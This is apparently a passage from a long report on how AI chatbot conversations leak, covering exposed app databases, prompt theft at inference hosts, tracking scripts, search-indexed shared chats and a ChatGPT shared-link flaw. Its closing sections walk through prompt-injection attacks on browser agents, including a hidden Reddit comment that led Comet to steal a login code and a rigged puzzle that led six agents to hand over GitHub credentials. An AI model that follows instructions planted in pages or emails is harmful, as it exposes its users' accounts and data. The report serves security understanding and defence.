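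AI coding is not the only cause of these exposures. Appthority's scan found the same fault in ordinary apps years ago, and 9to5Mac points out that nobody has shown whether AI tools built the apps in the CovertLabs registry. Experienced companies also expose data when they change a setting for one purpose and forget to check what else it affects. WotNot, which provides chatbots to businesses, gave this explanation after it exposed 346,000 files, including identity documents and medical records, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chatbot provider exposes 346,000 customer files*.

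Developers face little outside pressure to find such faults. Apple's reviewers apparently don't check the database behind an app. Oversecured said in March 2026 that no regulator had penalised an AI companion app for this kind of security flaw, although some had acted over privacy notices, age checks and child safety.

Large AI companies have made similar mistakes. In 2023, Microsoft's AI researchers published a link that exposed 38 terabytes of data, including passwords and more than 30,000 internal messages. Microsoft said that no customer data was involved (Fortune, 2023). In a closer parallel, the security company Wiz found in January 2025 that a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese model provider, was open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, which included users' chats.

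### What is known about harm to users

These reports show that strangers could have read the chats, but they seldom show that a criminal did. In the Chat & Ask AI case, the only person known to have copied messages is Harry, who took his sample for research. Cybernews found no sign of theft at 302.ai. The companion apps' stream was at greater risk because search engines that catalogue internet-connected devices had already listed it, but there is no public evidence that anyone used its contents.

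A lack of evidence that anyone read an open database is weak reassurance. Reading one doesn't require breaking in, so the developer may notice nothing unusual, and a developer who forgot the access rules may not have kept useful records of who connected. Intruders do find such databases. In 42% of the 285 open Firebase databases in the Cybernews study, researchers found tables labelled "proof of concept", which suggests that someone had got in and left a mark. Some also contained administrator accounts with email addresses that looked like an attacker's. Many of these databases were still open. The marks show that strangers could change the data, but not whether they copied any chats.

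None of the reports on these chat exposures identifies a user who suffered blackmail, fraud or public embarrassment as a result. The clearest losses came when strangers used developers' AI keys. PointGuard AI lists bills of $15,400 for a solo developer and about $128,000 for a Japanese company.

Breaches at Tea, an app for women that doesn't offer an AI chatbot, show that attackers are interested in this kind of material. Willison reproduces the company's July 2025 statement confirming that hackers had accessed an old data store. Tea had previously required selfies and identity documents at sign-up. Days later, 404 Media confirmed a second breach that exposed more than a million private messages, some sent that same week.

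## Chats leaked by the companies behind an app

A developer can set every database rule correctly and still expose users' chats, because other companies handle them too. A user's question about a lump may pass through a routing company and a hosting company, and the app's website may also run code from a company that measures what visitors do. In October and November 2026, researchers published two large tests of where chat text ends up.

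### What each company can read

The router and the host can each read the whole prompt and the whole reply, because encryption protects the text only while it travels between one company and the next. The router unscrambles the prompt with a key it shares with the app, then scrambles it again with a different key to send it to the host over a separate connection.

The router has to decrypt the message to find out which model the developer asked for, because the model's name is encrypted along with the prompt. Some hosts use sealed hardware meant to keep their own staff from reading prompts, but an ordinary host has no such barrier.

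These companies know less about who wrote the text. The company running the router can identify the developer's account that sent a request, while the host may be able to identify only the router. Neither needs the user's name, but the prompt may include it, as the woman's did after she asked for help with her CV.

An analytics supplier's code, which measures how people use a website, runs in the user's browser rather than on this route. The text there has to be readable for the user. The supplier may receive only a chat's title, or everything on the page. Unlike a router or host, it often also learns the user's email address.

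### Two million prompts with fake secrets

A customer can't normally see whether anyone reads a prompt along the way. To test this, HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, and his team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*. Each prompt contained bait, which security researchers call canary tokens, in the form of web links and login details that appeared nowhere else.

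The bait included keys to accounts at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers and storage. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) explains that the keys worked, but the accounts were empty and recorded all activity. A stranger could learn a key only from the prompt that contained it or from a copy of that prompt. When someone used a key, Dragos could look up the prompt it came from and the model, router and privacy setting used for that request.

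Suppose Dragos sends one key to a host in Texas and a different key to a host in Ireland, and a stranger logs in with the Texas key that evening. The leak must have come from the Texas host or a company that handles data for it. If the request went through a router, the router could also be the source. If keys sent to the same host by other routes leak too, the host is the more likely source.

The team also mapped the routes. It put a link to an image on Dragos's server in some prompts, so any system that fetched the image revealed its internet address and the time of the fetch. Other requests contained small deliberate errors. Each router wrapped its own error message around the one it had received, which exposed the chain of companies behind it. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, several hundred of which included a system it could not identify. One seller secretly added about 1,000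 tokens, or pieces of words, to every prompt.

### Break-ins at three hosts

Dragos found attackers stealing data from three hosts, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest break-in began in mid-July, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). Dragos discovered the largest break-in through a couple of hundred AWS keys it had sent to one host during a few short periods in late October, each in a single request. The attacker stole every request from those periods.

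Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the host had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concludes that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived, though KBY Technologies points out that this is an interpretation, not a confirmed cause. If Dragos is right, deleting prompts after processing could not have protected them, because the attacker had already copied them. Some of the requests stolen from the other two hosts had a zero-retention setting, but Moore wrote that a privacy setting doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

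The thief in the largest case tried some keys within hours, searched the accounts for files and more passwords, and tried to add new users to keep access. One attacker seems to have broken into two of the hosts, since someone used secrets from both on the same rented server. The hosts were processing real customers' requests alongside the bait, and Dragos is almost certain that the attackers copied the real requests too. An attacker who copies everything has no reason to leave them out, but the experiment can't show how many there were.

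One host, Together AI, has since told customers in detail how it leaked stored prompts from June and July (*Security event*, 2026). The company had collected samples of requests to three models for software testing and kept them in a private folder at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. One of its own AI coding agents then accidentally published a login credential for that folder (Faisal, 2026, *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*). An outsider downloaded the samples, which included five of the researchers' fake credentials. The outsider then tested secrets found in the prompts, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*.

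Dragos has not named its three hosts, so it isn't certain that Together is one of them. Together's leak also worked differently from the late-October thefts. Together's samples could be stolen because the company had kept them, so deleting them sooner would have helped.

Attackers have also broken into at least one host that sells extra privacy. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes how an intruder used a flaw in SGLang, the software that runs models on the company's servers. On 8 November, the intruder could have seen requests as one server processed them, including requests in the company's confidential mode. The intruder also took the chat histories of 18 AI agents that ran on an older system without that mode. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had opened the stored conversations of its discontinued Private Chat service.

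### Prompts read without a break-in

Other people read the bait by signing up as sellers on an open marketplace for AI models, where individuals can resell access to a model and requests go to the seller with the lowest price. Dragos found that these sellers undercut everyone else, turned on ordinary request logging and collected the prompts they received. They appeared to be private individuals on home internet connections. One person, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed each login attempt by hand, then tested several AWS keys from the same computer.

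A developer could end up using this marketplace without choosing it. One of those AWS keys had gone through a router that was forwarding some of its traffic there without telling customers. The router's operator has told Dragos that it stopped doing this. Dragos doesn't name the router or the marketplace, and doesn't connect the marketplace to OpenRouter.

Dragos also found that a Chinese AI company's systems had opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models between July and October. These included about two-thirds of the requests that Dragos had marked as zero retention or no data collection. Choosing an American host for the same models didn't prevent this, so at least the links were reaching the Chinese company. Software on another cloud service also tried to download private code collections mentioned in the prompts, but only for this company's models.

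Dragos's original post did not name the company, but Dragos later identified it as MiniMax, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), which cites Reuters. *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) reports that OpenRouter had already warned its users by email that a third party might have read their exchanges with MiniMax models. The planted links were opened 40 to 130 hours after the requests. OpenRouter advised users to replace any keys they had sent.

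According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, MiniMax replied on 24 November that a security monitoring system was the cause. The system had extracted links from some requests forwarded by other companies, stored the links in security logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax said that it had recorded only links and internet addresses. It found no sign in the requests it checked that anything else in the prompts or replies had reached outsiders. It has deleted the recorded links and switched the system off for the forwarding routes it has confirmed. However, Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models, told customers who had used three of those models to treat any secret in their prompts as exposed.

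### What an opened link proves

The stolen keys are much stronger evidence than the opened links. A security service might test a leaked key to warn its owner, but it would not try to add its own users to the account. It also would not take passwords out of prompts and type in each login attempt by hand, as the person in France did. Programs open links for many harmless reasons. A model with a search tool may open one to answer the question, a scanner may check it for malicious software, and a messaging app may fetch a preview. One large American provider kept returning to a planted link for more than two months after a single request to its search service, but it may just have added the page to a search index.

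MiniMax's explanation is therefore plausible, and a delay of several days fits a system that stores links and checks them later. But the explanation doesn't excuse the storage, because a customer who asks for zero retention does not expect part of the prompt to stay in a log for days. The link may also be the most private part of the prompt, because anyone with the link to a shared document can often open the document.

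One incident is harder to explain by automatic scanning alone. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt containing a secret link, someone posted the link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos concluded that the person who posted the link was reading a stored copy of the full prompt, because Dragos had told the provider only the link's first eight characters.

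The people in that chat may have been employees looking into Dragos's complaint. If the company kept links in a separate log, as MiniMax describes, they could have found the complete link there without seeing the rest of the prompt. Either way, someone could still look up part of a customer's text more than three weeks after the request.

The experiment also misses many leaks, because Dragos detects a reader only when that person or program uses the bait. It misses an employee who reads a conversation out of curiosity, a company that trains a model on the text, and a blackmailer who ignores the keys and looks for medical secrets. A careful thief may also recognise the bait or wait until the researchers have stopped watching. The results show that at least three hosts had break-ins, but not that the others are safe or what share of all prompts outsiders read.

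### OpenRouter's response

OpenRouter removed three hosts from its service based on its own investigations. It also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, each one host's entry point for a particular model. The researchers had flagged some of the hosts involved, and OpenRouter removed other endpoints as a precaution. It says the findings showed no break-in at OpenRouter itself and it has notified all customers who may be affected.

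OpenRouter wants suitable assurances and checks before it restores the status of any of these endpoints, and it is adapting Dragos's method to test hosts continuously. Its announcement links to notices from the hosts Together, Novita and Phala, but OpenRouter acknowledges that not all the affected companies have published one. As of 1 December, OpenRouter had not named the three hosts it removed. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether they are the three in which Dragos found attackers. A developer who received no notice therefore has to trust that OpenRouter's list of affected customers is complete.

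Developers who restricted their requests to zero-retention hosts were using the strictest setting available. OpenRouter has since withdrawn the zero-retention label from some of the endpoints that received their requests.

### How leaks at a host reach an app's users

Stolen cloud keys are mainly a problem for developers, since people asking medical questions don't paste AWS keys into the chat. Most of the advice that followed, such as replacing keys and avoiding reseller marketplaces, is also for developers. But the attackers copied whole requests. If a wrapper app's developer was using one of the three hosts while this was happening, the stolen text probably included questions from the app's users. Dragos tested AI services, not phone apps, so it can't show which apps were affected. OpenRouter notifies its own customers, and the app's users find out only if the developer passes the warning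 on.

One case that clearly affected users involved Notion, a notes and document-sharing app with a built-in AI assistant. Notion was sending some users' AI chats to a host called Fireworks. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), the incident affected fewer than 1% of workspaces, the shared areas that teams or individuals keep in the app.

Notion sent the stolen chats to Fireworks for a feature called Insights, not to get answers. Insights sorts conversations into categories to help customers understand how they use AI. A user who asked the assistant a private question might have expected a host to see it, but would be unlikely to expect another copy to be made for statistics. For the vast majority of affected workspaces, the chats had no label showing who wrote them or where they came from, which makes them harder to trace unless the conversation itself names the person.

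Fireworks had promised in its contract with Notion not to store any data, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*. Notion discovered during its investigation that Fireworks had stored some anyway. A customer can't see inside a host's computers to check that it complies with such a contract.

The weak point may have been a company that supplied Fireworks, Notion's own supplier. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes two attacks. On 23 October, criminals attacked a cloud company that rented development computers to Fireworks, and a day later they used it to reach those computers. They took datasets in the second attack, probably including the Notion chats. To assess this risk, a Notion user would have had to judge the cloud company's security.

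The users also heard about it late. On 2 November, Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test material. Notion disconnected from Fireworks the next morning and deleted its data there a day later. Fireworks did not warn until 6 November that the intruders might have customer data as well. Notion contacted the affected customers on 9 November, more than two weeks after the second attack, and advised them to treat the chats as exposed and replace any passwords in them.

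### How a tracking script picks up a chat

Chats in a web browser can also leak without a break-in or a careless host. Many websites include small programs, called scripts, from companies such as Google and Meta that count visitors, measure whether adverts work or record how people move around a page. Once a site's developer adds a script, it can read the page much as the site's own code can. On a shop's website, it might report that a visitor opened a page about running shoes.

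A chatbot's website usually gives each conversation its own page, with a title based on what the user wrote. The woman's chat might appear in her browser tab as "Breast lump advice". When she opens it, the script sends that title to the tracking company as an ordinary page view. The developer may only have wanted to count visits, but the tracking company also receives the subject of her conversation.

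Some scripts collect much more. Microsoft Clarity, the tool for replaying visits, reads text across the whole page. On two chatbot sites, it captured what the user had written even before the site produced a title. Another site, You.com, put the user's question in the page's web address, so every script that reported the address also reported the question.

The tracking company often gets the email address from the sign-up form, which a script can read as the user fills it in. The script also stores a cookie with an identification number in the browser and attaches that number to later reports. If the company receives an email address on Monday and "Breast lump advice" on Tuesday, both with the same number, it can connect the two. Some sites send only a code calculated from the email address. This hides the address from strangers, but a company that already has the address can calculate the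 same code and match the two.

### What 42 chatbot websites sent to trackers

In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) audited 42 chatbot websites in May 2026 to find out how common this is. Twenty-five were general chatbots and 17 specialised in education, health or legal advice. The researchers opened accounts and started two conversations on each site. They asked the general chatbots about the weather in a city and then for a dentist, and asked the specialised ones more sensitive questions, such as one about anxiety and medication. They then switched between the conversations, recorded everything the browser sent, and searched it for the exact questions and the titles the site had given the chats.

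| What the site sent to outside trackers | General chatbots (25) | Specialised chatbots (17) | All (42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation's title | 13 | 8 | 21 |
| The user's exact words | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| The title, and also the user's email address | 11 | 8 | 19 |
| Title and email address to the same company | 8 | 7 | 15 |

Bekos and colleagues saw a direct connection for six of the eight general chatbots in the last row, because both items were in one message or carried the same identifier. For the other two, the tracking company would have to guess the connection from clues such as the user's internet address. AI Lawyer sent Meta and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, the conversation's title and the user's email address in the same message. Health chatbots sent the fewest messages to trackers, but some contained users' exact words, including a description of anxiety and poor sleep.

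The researchers were then able to test nine of the general chatbots in a modified browser that recorded which script read which part of the page. Six leaked the title or question as soon as the user sent a message, and all nine leaked the title when the user returned to an earlier conversation. On Writesonic, deleting a chat sent its title to Google again. An audit that sends only one message would miss many of these leaks, because some scripts report the page before the chat has a title.

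*Tracking Conversations* (2026), which appears to be the University of California, Davis audit of 20 chatbots mentioned earlier, found no conversation text or user identities reaching outside companies from the private-chat mode that some chatbots offer.

Both audits show what trackers received, but not what Google, Meta or the others did with it. A chat title may reveal a diagnosis or may just be "Weather question". Bekos and colleagues accepted every request for tracking consent and tested from the eastern United States, so a European who refuses cookies may see different results. They used free accounts on websites and did not test phone apps, which may contain other trackers. They also did not count data that stays within one company, so a conversation with Gemini that reaches Google's own systems does not appear in the table.

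Even with those limits, the audit is more relevant to ordinary users than the Dragos experiment, because the researchers used the chatbots as any visitor would. They also found leaks in well-known chatbots. During the audit, ChatGPT was sending titles to Meta and email addresses to Google, and Grok was sending titles to Google. Both companies had removed the trackers before the study was published. Lawsuits against OpenAI and Perplexity allege similar leaks, although the researchers found none at Perplexity.

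Several of the sites said in their privacy notices that they don't share user data for targeted advertising, but advertising scripts on their pages were collecting conversation titles. The researchers suspect that these companies installed ordinary website tools without noticing what the tools would read on a chatbot's page. Such leaks can be simple to fix. TheLawGPT, a legal chatbot, stopped its leak by changing the tracker's settings after the researchers contacted it.

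## Chats made public through shared links

Some chats have become public after the user pressed a button marked "share". Suppose the woman wants her sister's opinion on what the chatbot wrote about the lump. She presses the button, pastes the link into a message and assumes that only her sister will read the chat.

### What the share button does

On most chatbots, the share button copies the conversation and gives the copy its own web address, as Nolan (2026) explains in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*. Anyone with the address can read the copy, usually without signing in. The link doesn't give access to the user's account or unshared chats.

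Strangers can't realistically guess such an address, but a search engine may find it. Search engines run programs that follow links from one public page to the next and add each page to an index. If the sister posts the link on a public forum to ask for advice, one of these programs can follow it to the chat. Anyone who searches for the right words can then find the woman's question.

A website can keep shared chats out of search results with a noindex tag, a short instruction in a page's code that asks search engines not to list the page. *Ever shared a Claude chat?* (Horne, 2026) quotes Google as saying that it always respects such instructions. Without the tag, a search engine can list a shared chat like any other public page.

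### Three cases from 2025

In June 2025, people using Meta's AI chatbots posted conversations, audio clips and images to a public feed, apparently by accident, according to Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026). Strangers could see these posts by scrolling. Horne notes that the app had displayed a disclaimer about how the feature worked, but those users had ignored or misunderstood it.

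Within weeks, the magazine Fast Company found thousands of ChatGPT conversations in Google's results. In one, according to Fast Company Middle East, a user wrote in detail about their sex life, unhappiness in a foreign country and what they said was post-traumatic stress disorder. A researcher then collected a much larger set. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* reports that the set included what appeared to be non-disclosure agreements, discussions of confidential contracts and questions about relationships.

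ChatGPT opened shared chats to search engines only if users ticked a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable" after pressing "share". Smaller, lighter text below the box explained that the chat could then appear in search results, according to *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results*, an Ars Technica report copied to the Link mailing list. Many people may have ticked the box because they thought the link wouldn't work otherwise, or that "discoverable" meant their friends could open it.

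OpenAI at first defended the label as "sufficiently clear". But by 1 August, its head of security, Dane Stuckey, had announced that the company was removing the option, as Malwarebytes' *OpenAI kills “short-lived experiment” where ChatGPT chats could be found on Google* (2025) reports. He said the feature gave people too many opportunities to share things by accident. The chats disappeared from Google, but for a while people could still find some through Bing and DuckDuckGo, according to APH Networks' *After Backlash, ChatGPT Removes Option to Have Private Chats Indexed by Google*.

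Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, exposed more chats than ChatGPT did. InternetUA's *Скандал із приватністю. Як приватні бесіди з Claude потрапили в пошуковики* (2026), a Ukrainian news item based on BBC reporting, puts the number at hundreds of thousands. Nolan attributes the problem to share links that chatbots published automatically and left open to search engines, often without users' knowledge. This describes Grok better than ChatGPT, where users had to tick a box first.

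### Whether users chose to publish their chats

The same problem returned in July 2026, when Reddit users found a search that brought up the Claude chats mentioned earlier. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* reports at least 200, while Staunstrup (2026) reports thousands in *Delade AI-samtal dyker upp i sökmotorer*. Some contained CVs with names and contact details, and others reportedly contained the keys to cryptocurrency wallets, which would let a stranger take the money.

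Anthropic replied that users control whether they share a conversation and that sharing makes it public. It said it had not given search engines any list of shared chats, and that search engines could find a link only after someone had posted it where they could see it. Schneier (2026) sums up Anthropic's position as "it's not their problem" in *Some Claude Chats Are Searchable on Google*. Google replied that website owners decide which pages search engines may list.

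This reply is partly correct, since every exposed Claude chat was one that somebody had shared. Google also thinks people may have posted the links on social media or forums. But the person who posts a link may not have written the chat. If the sister posts the woman's link on a forum, the woman has agreed only to let her sister read the chat.

Claude's sharing screen said that "anyone with the link" could view the chat but did not mention search engines, so a user could reasonably take this to mean only the people she sent it to. ChatGPT's screen did mention search engines, though in small print, and the option was off unless the user ticked a box. The argument that users chose to publish is therefore stronger for ChatGPT than for Claude or Grok. But many people still published private chats by accident, as Willison (2025) notes in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it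 is to design privacy*. OpenAI itself decided that the option caused too many mistakes.

Anthropic could also have prevented the problem from the start with the controls that Google offers to every website. It apparently used them once the Reddit discussion attracted attention, and the chats soon disappeared from Google's results. It had reason to act earlier, because Forbes had reported a similar exposure of Claude chats the year before. MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search* quotes Anthropic's reply at that time, which was almost word for word the same as its later one. Keeping shared chats out of search by default would have very little downside for users who want to send a chat to one person, since they gain nothing from having it in a search engine.

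Acting afterwards is less effective, because many of the Claude links still worked for anyone who already had them, and people had saved and circulated copies. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Think before you link* points out that removing a chat from search results may not remove every copy. Google also still listed some artifacts, which are documents and small apps that users create with Claude and can share in the same way. Those Axios found included business plans and a document on how to conduct a clinical trial. Users can switch off their old links in Claude's privacy settings, but they have to remember that they created them.

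### What 100,000 shared chats contained

Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Confessions*, studied how much private information people publish this way. In August 2025, they collected 102,627 shared conversations that search engines had indexed or web archives had saved. They were able to analyse 100,342 of these: 87,035 from ChatGPT, 10,736 from Google's Gemini and 2,571 from Microsoft's Copilot.

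The researchers kept only what users had typed, because a chatbot's reply may contain made-up examples, such as email addresses. A program searched this text for items with a fixed format, such as phone numbers, and replaced each one with a placeholder. A language model running on the team's own computer then looked for details that depend on context, such as an illness or an employer. It used a list of 44 kinds of private data and scored each finding on how sensitive it was, how easily it could identify someone, and whether the user had revealed the information or only mentioned the subject. A message containing someone's social security number therefore counted as more serious than a question about the format of such numbers.

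The software found private data in 8,131 of the conversations, or 8%. It rated 76% of its 9,623 findings as low risk, 21% as high risk and 2.6% as critical. The critical category included passwords, financial account details, health records of identifiable people and information about children. By this count, at most 2.2% of all the conversations contained a high-risk or critical finding.

The overall rate mainly reflects ChatGPT, which supplied most of the sample. The software found private data in 7% of ChatGPT conversations, 10% of Gemini's and 37% of Copilot's. The Copilot sample is small, and people may use Copilot for different tasks, so its higher rate doesn't show that Copilot is less safe.

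Three privacy experts read 200 of the conversations to check the software. The software and the majority of the experts agreed in 77.5% of cases on whether a conversation contained private data. The experts confirmed 69 of the 83 conversations the software had flagged, but also found private data in 31 of the 117 it had not flagged. If it missed private data at a similar rate in the full collection, the true share would be well above 8%. However, the researchers deliberately included conversations with and without problems, so the 200 may not represent the rest. The software also flagged locations about twice as often as the experts did, so locations' 39% share of its findings is probably too high.

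Longer conversations were more likely to contain private data. The researchers had to split 2,036 of the longest into pieces for the software to read, and 20% of these conversations contained private data, about two and a half times the overall rate. Among conversations split into more than twelve pieces, the rate was often close to or above half. Most of the critical findings were in very long chats.

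Some of this increase is to be expected, because a longer text has more room for private details and the software checked each piece separately, which gave it more chances to raise a false alarm. In long chats, about 60% of the private details came in the last quarter of the user's messages, compared with 13% in the first quarter. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that people may become less careful as a conversation goes on, but they acknowledge that users could also be describing a problem in general terms first and adding the specifics later.

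Under either explanation, the share button is riskier because it copies the whole conversation. A user may share a chat for one useful answer near the beginning and forget that she gave her address twenty messages later.

Mollaeefar and colleagues argue that chats in general contain even more private data than their sample, because people share only chats they consider fit for others to see. Their count also leaves out uploaded files and the chatbots' replies. Checking conversations by hand, they found that some users had uploaded CVs and medical prescriptions, and that chatbots had sometimes repeated personal details from earlier chats.

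The argument is plausible for a question about a lump, which few people would publish on purpose. But the sample includes no unshared chats for comparison, and shared chats may differ from them in other ways. For example, people may be more likely to share a long piece of work, such as help with a CV, than a quick question about the weather, and the CV contains more personal details. The study shows that thousands of public chats contained private data, but not how common such data is in unshared chats.

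It also doesn't show how many of the users minded that their chats were public. Users who published their own names and jobs may have intended to. But some of the names in the chats belonged to other people, who had no say in whether the user shared the chat.

### A shared chat that could attack its reader

Until late October 2026, attackers could access the private ChatGPT conversations of people who had never shared one. An attacker could prepare a conversation, share it in the normal way and get into the account of a signed-in user who opened the link. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Parameter discovered this flaw.

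The flaw involved two ordinary ChatGPT features. One of them, Preview, turns program code in a chat into a small working web page. Since a stranger may have written the code, ChatGPT runs it in a closed frame at a different web address. The same-origin policy, the browser rule that separates websites, then stops the preview from reading the ChatGPT page around it, and this protection worked as intended.

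The other feature draws interactive graphs. To display one, ChatGPT loaded a maths library called MathLive into its main page, and MathLive accepted messages about its on-screen keyboard. Websites can send each other such messages through the browser even when they can't read each other's content. Goyal compares this to a mail slot. Accepting a message is safe only if the receiving program checks who sent it.

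MathLive didn't check where messages came from, and it accepted messages containing web page code. A preview in the same chat could therefore pass code to MathLive, which inserted it into the main page. The browser then treated the attacker's code as part of ChatGPT. Another safeguard limited which websites could supply scripts to the page, but YouTube was on the approved list, and the researchers found a way to deliver their script through it.

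The script could do almost anything the signed-in user could do on the site. In Parameter's test, it listed the victim's recent conversations, opened a private one and sent part of it to the researchers' server. In the most reliable version, the victim had to click the Preview button once, according to The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026). In a later version, the victim only had to open the link.

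OpenAI fixed the flaw eight days after Parameter reported it. KIberblick's *ChatGPT* (2026) gives the dates:

| Date in October 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 | Parameter finds the weakness in the live website |
| 18 | Parameter reports it to OpenAI |
| 21 | OpenAI reproduces the attack and raises it to the most serious category |
| 22–23 | OpenAI fixes one of the two versions of its website and blocks part of the attack |
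| 26 | OpenAI completes the fix in both versions and pays a $5,000 reward |
| 28 | Parameter publishes its report |

In *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, Willison (2026) considers the reward "a bit cheap" for such a serious flaw. OpenAI fixed the flaw on its own website, so everyone got the fix at once without installing anything.

Parameter said that it used only its own test accounts and that its tests harmed no ordinary users, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026). There is no public evidence that anyone else used the flaw, but Parameter's statement covers only its own work and doesn't rule out that an attacker found the flaw earlier.

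Shared ChatGPT chats had carried hostile code before. BeyondMachines' *Vulnerability in ChatGPT allowed for malicious SVG* describes a flaw, present until 30 March 2025, that let attackers hide code in image files inside a shared conversation and use it for phishing. In both cases the links led to the real ChatGPT website, so the usual advice to check a link's address would not have helped. InternetUA relays the more useful advice to open links from unknown sources in a private browser tab without signing in. A script that runs there has no logged-in session to use.

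## How a web page or an email takes control of a browser agent

The flaw in ChatGPT's shared links let a stranger's program run inside a user's account. A stranger may be able to attack a browser agent with a few ordinary sentences instead of a program.

In the invoice job described earlier, suppose a stranger has sent the user a message with "invoice" in the subject line. Further down, the stranger has written a note to the agent, claiming that the user also wants their latest bank statement sent to an accountant at a certain address. The user never opens this message, but the agent does, because it came up in the search. If the model treats the note as part of the job, the agent finds the statement and sends it. It then pays the real invoice and reports the payment.

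An attacker can use a web page or an email to take control of a browser agent without knowing the user's password. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the user doesn't have to click on anything the attacker sent. The term can be misleading, since the user usually still has to ask the agent to do something.

In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe several places to hide such a note. Attackers can put it in invisible text on their own websites. They can also post it as a comment on a site they don't control, such as Reddit or Facebook, so users can't protect themselves just by avoiding suspicious websites.

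### Why a model can't reliably separate instructions from data

Websites once had a similar problem with databases. If a site pasted a visitor's words into a database command, the visitor could type a command of their own and the database would run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's words separately, so the database treats the words only as data, even if they include a command.

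A language model receives the user's instructions and the content of a web page as one sequence of text, with no built-in separation between them. Developers can add markers that show where the page begins and ends, but the markers are part of the same sequence. Training the model to respect them makes it less likely to follow instructions in the page, but doesn't guarantee that it won't.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) asked 13 models to summarise web pages containing planted instructions. When the models received a page as plain text, they followed the instructions in up to 8% of tests, with smaller models doing worst. When the page kept its structure, such as its headings and hidden sections, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%, because structure helps a model recognise what it is reading.

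A browser agent also can't ignore every instruction on a page, because following them is often part of its job. For example, it may need to follow a shop's instruction to choose a delivery address before paying, or a sign-up form's instruction to enter a code from the user's email. The agent has to decide which instructions serve the user's request, and an attacker can write one that seems to. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, uses the term "intent collision" for when an agent combines the user's request and the attacker's text into one plan.

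Schneier (2025), in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, considers the weakness a fundamental property of current language models and thinks solving it will take new science. Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this isn't the kind of problem a company solves and moves on from.

### Comet and the hidden Reddit comment

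Brave's attack on Comet in the summer of 2025 was one of the earliest detailed demonstrations. The researchers hid instructions in a Reddit comment behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it. A test user opened the post in Comet and pressed the button to summarise the page.

Comet read the hidden text, opened the user's Perplexity account page and copied their email address. It then requested a one-time login code and read it in Gmail, where the user was already signed in. Finally, it posted the address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment. Anyone who read the reply in time could take over the Perplexity account.

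The user had asked only for a summary of one page, but Comet could also open the user's mailbox and post on Reddit. Chaikin and Sahib ask whether a browser needs that much access to summarise a discussion. If Comet had been unable to leave the page while summarising it, the comment could at worst have distorted the summary.

Perplexity released a fix two days after Brave reported the problem, but Brave found it incomplete. A later version seemed to work, so Brave published its findings on 20 August. Further tests then showed that Comet was still vulnerable to this kind of attack.

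In October, Chaikin and Sahib described two more attacks in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*. In the first, they wrote instructions on a web page in a colour that people could barely distinguish from the background. When a user took a screenshot of the page and asked Comet about it, Comet extracted the text and followed the instructions. The second attack targeted Fellou, another AI browser, which resisted hidden text better but obeyed visible instructions. Fellou sent a page's text to its model whenever users asked it to visit the page, even if they didn't request a summary. Willison noted that Brave's post didn't make clear whether either company had fixed the problem.

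Brave was developing its own browser agent, so it had a commercial reason to publicise faults in Comet, but other researchers found similar faults. Schneier cites a test in which Comet sent data from connected Gmail and calendar accounts to an outside system, and Perplexity's checks failed to stop it.

Fortune (2025) reported in October that social media users were already sharing successful prompt injections against Atlas, OpenAI's browser. OpenAI's head of security cited systems for detecting attacks and a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without being signed in to the user's accounts. Another feature, Watch Mode, is meant to keep users attentive while the agent is on a sensitive site.

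### Six agents and a rigged puzzle

In June 2026, the security company LayerX published an attack called BioShocking. It worked on all six products tested: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome.

The test user opened a web page with a puzzle and asked the agent to solve it. The puzzle accepted only wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. Once the agent had worked this out, the puzzle displayed instructions to open another page and copy the contents of a text box. That page was in the user's work account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The agent copied login details from there and passed them to the attacker as its final move in the puzzle. None of the six agents refused or raised an alarm.

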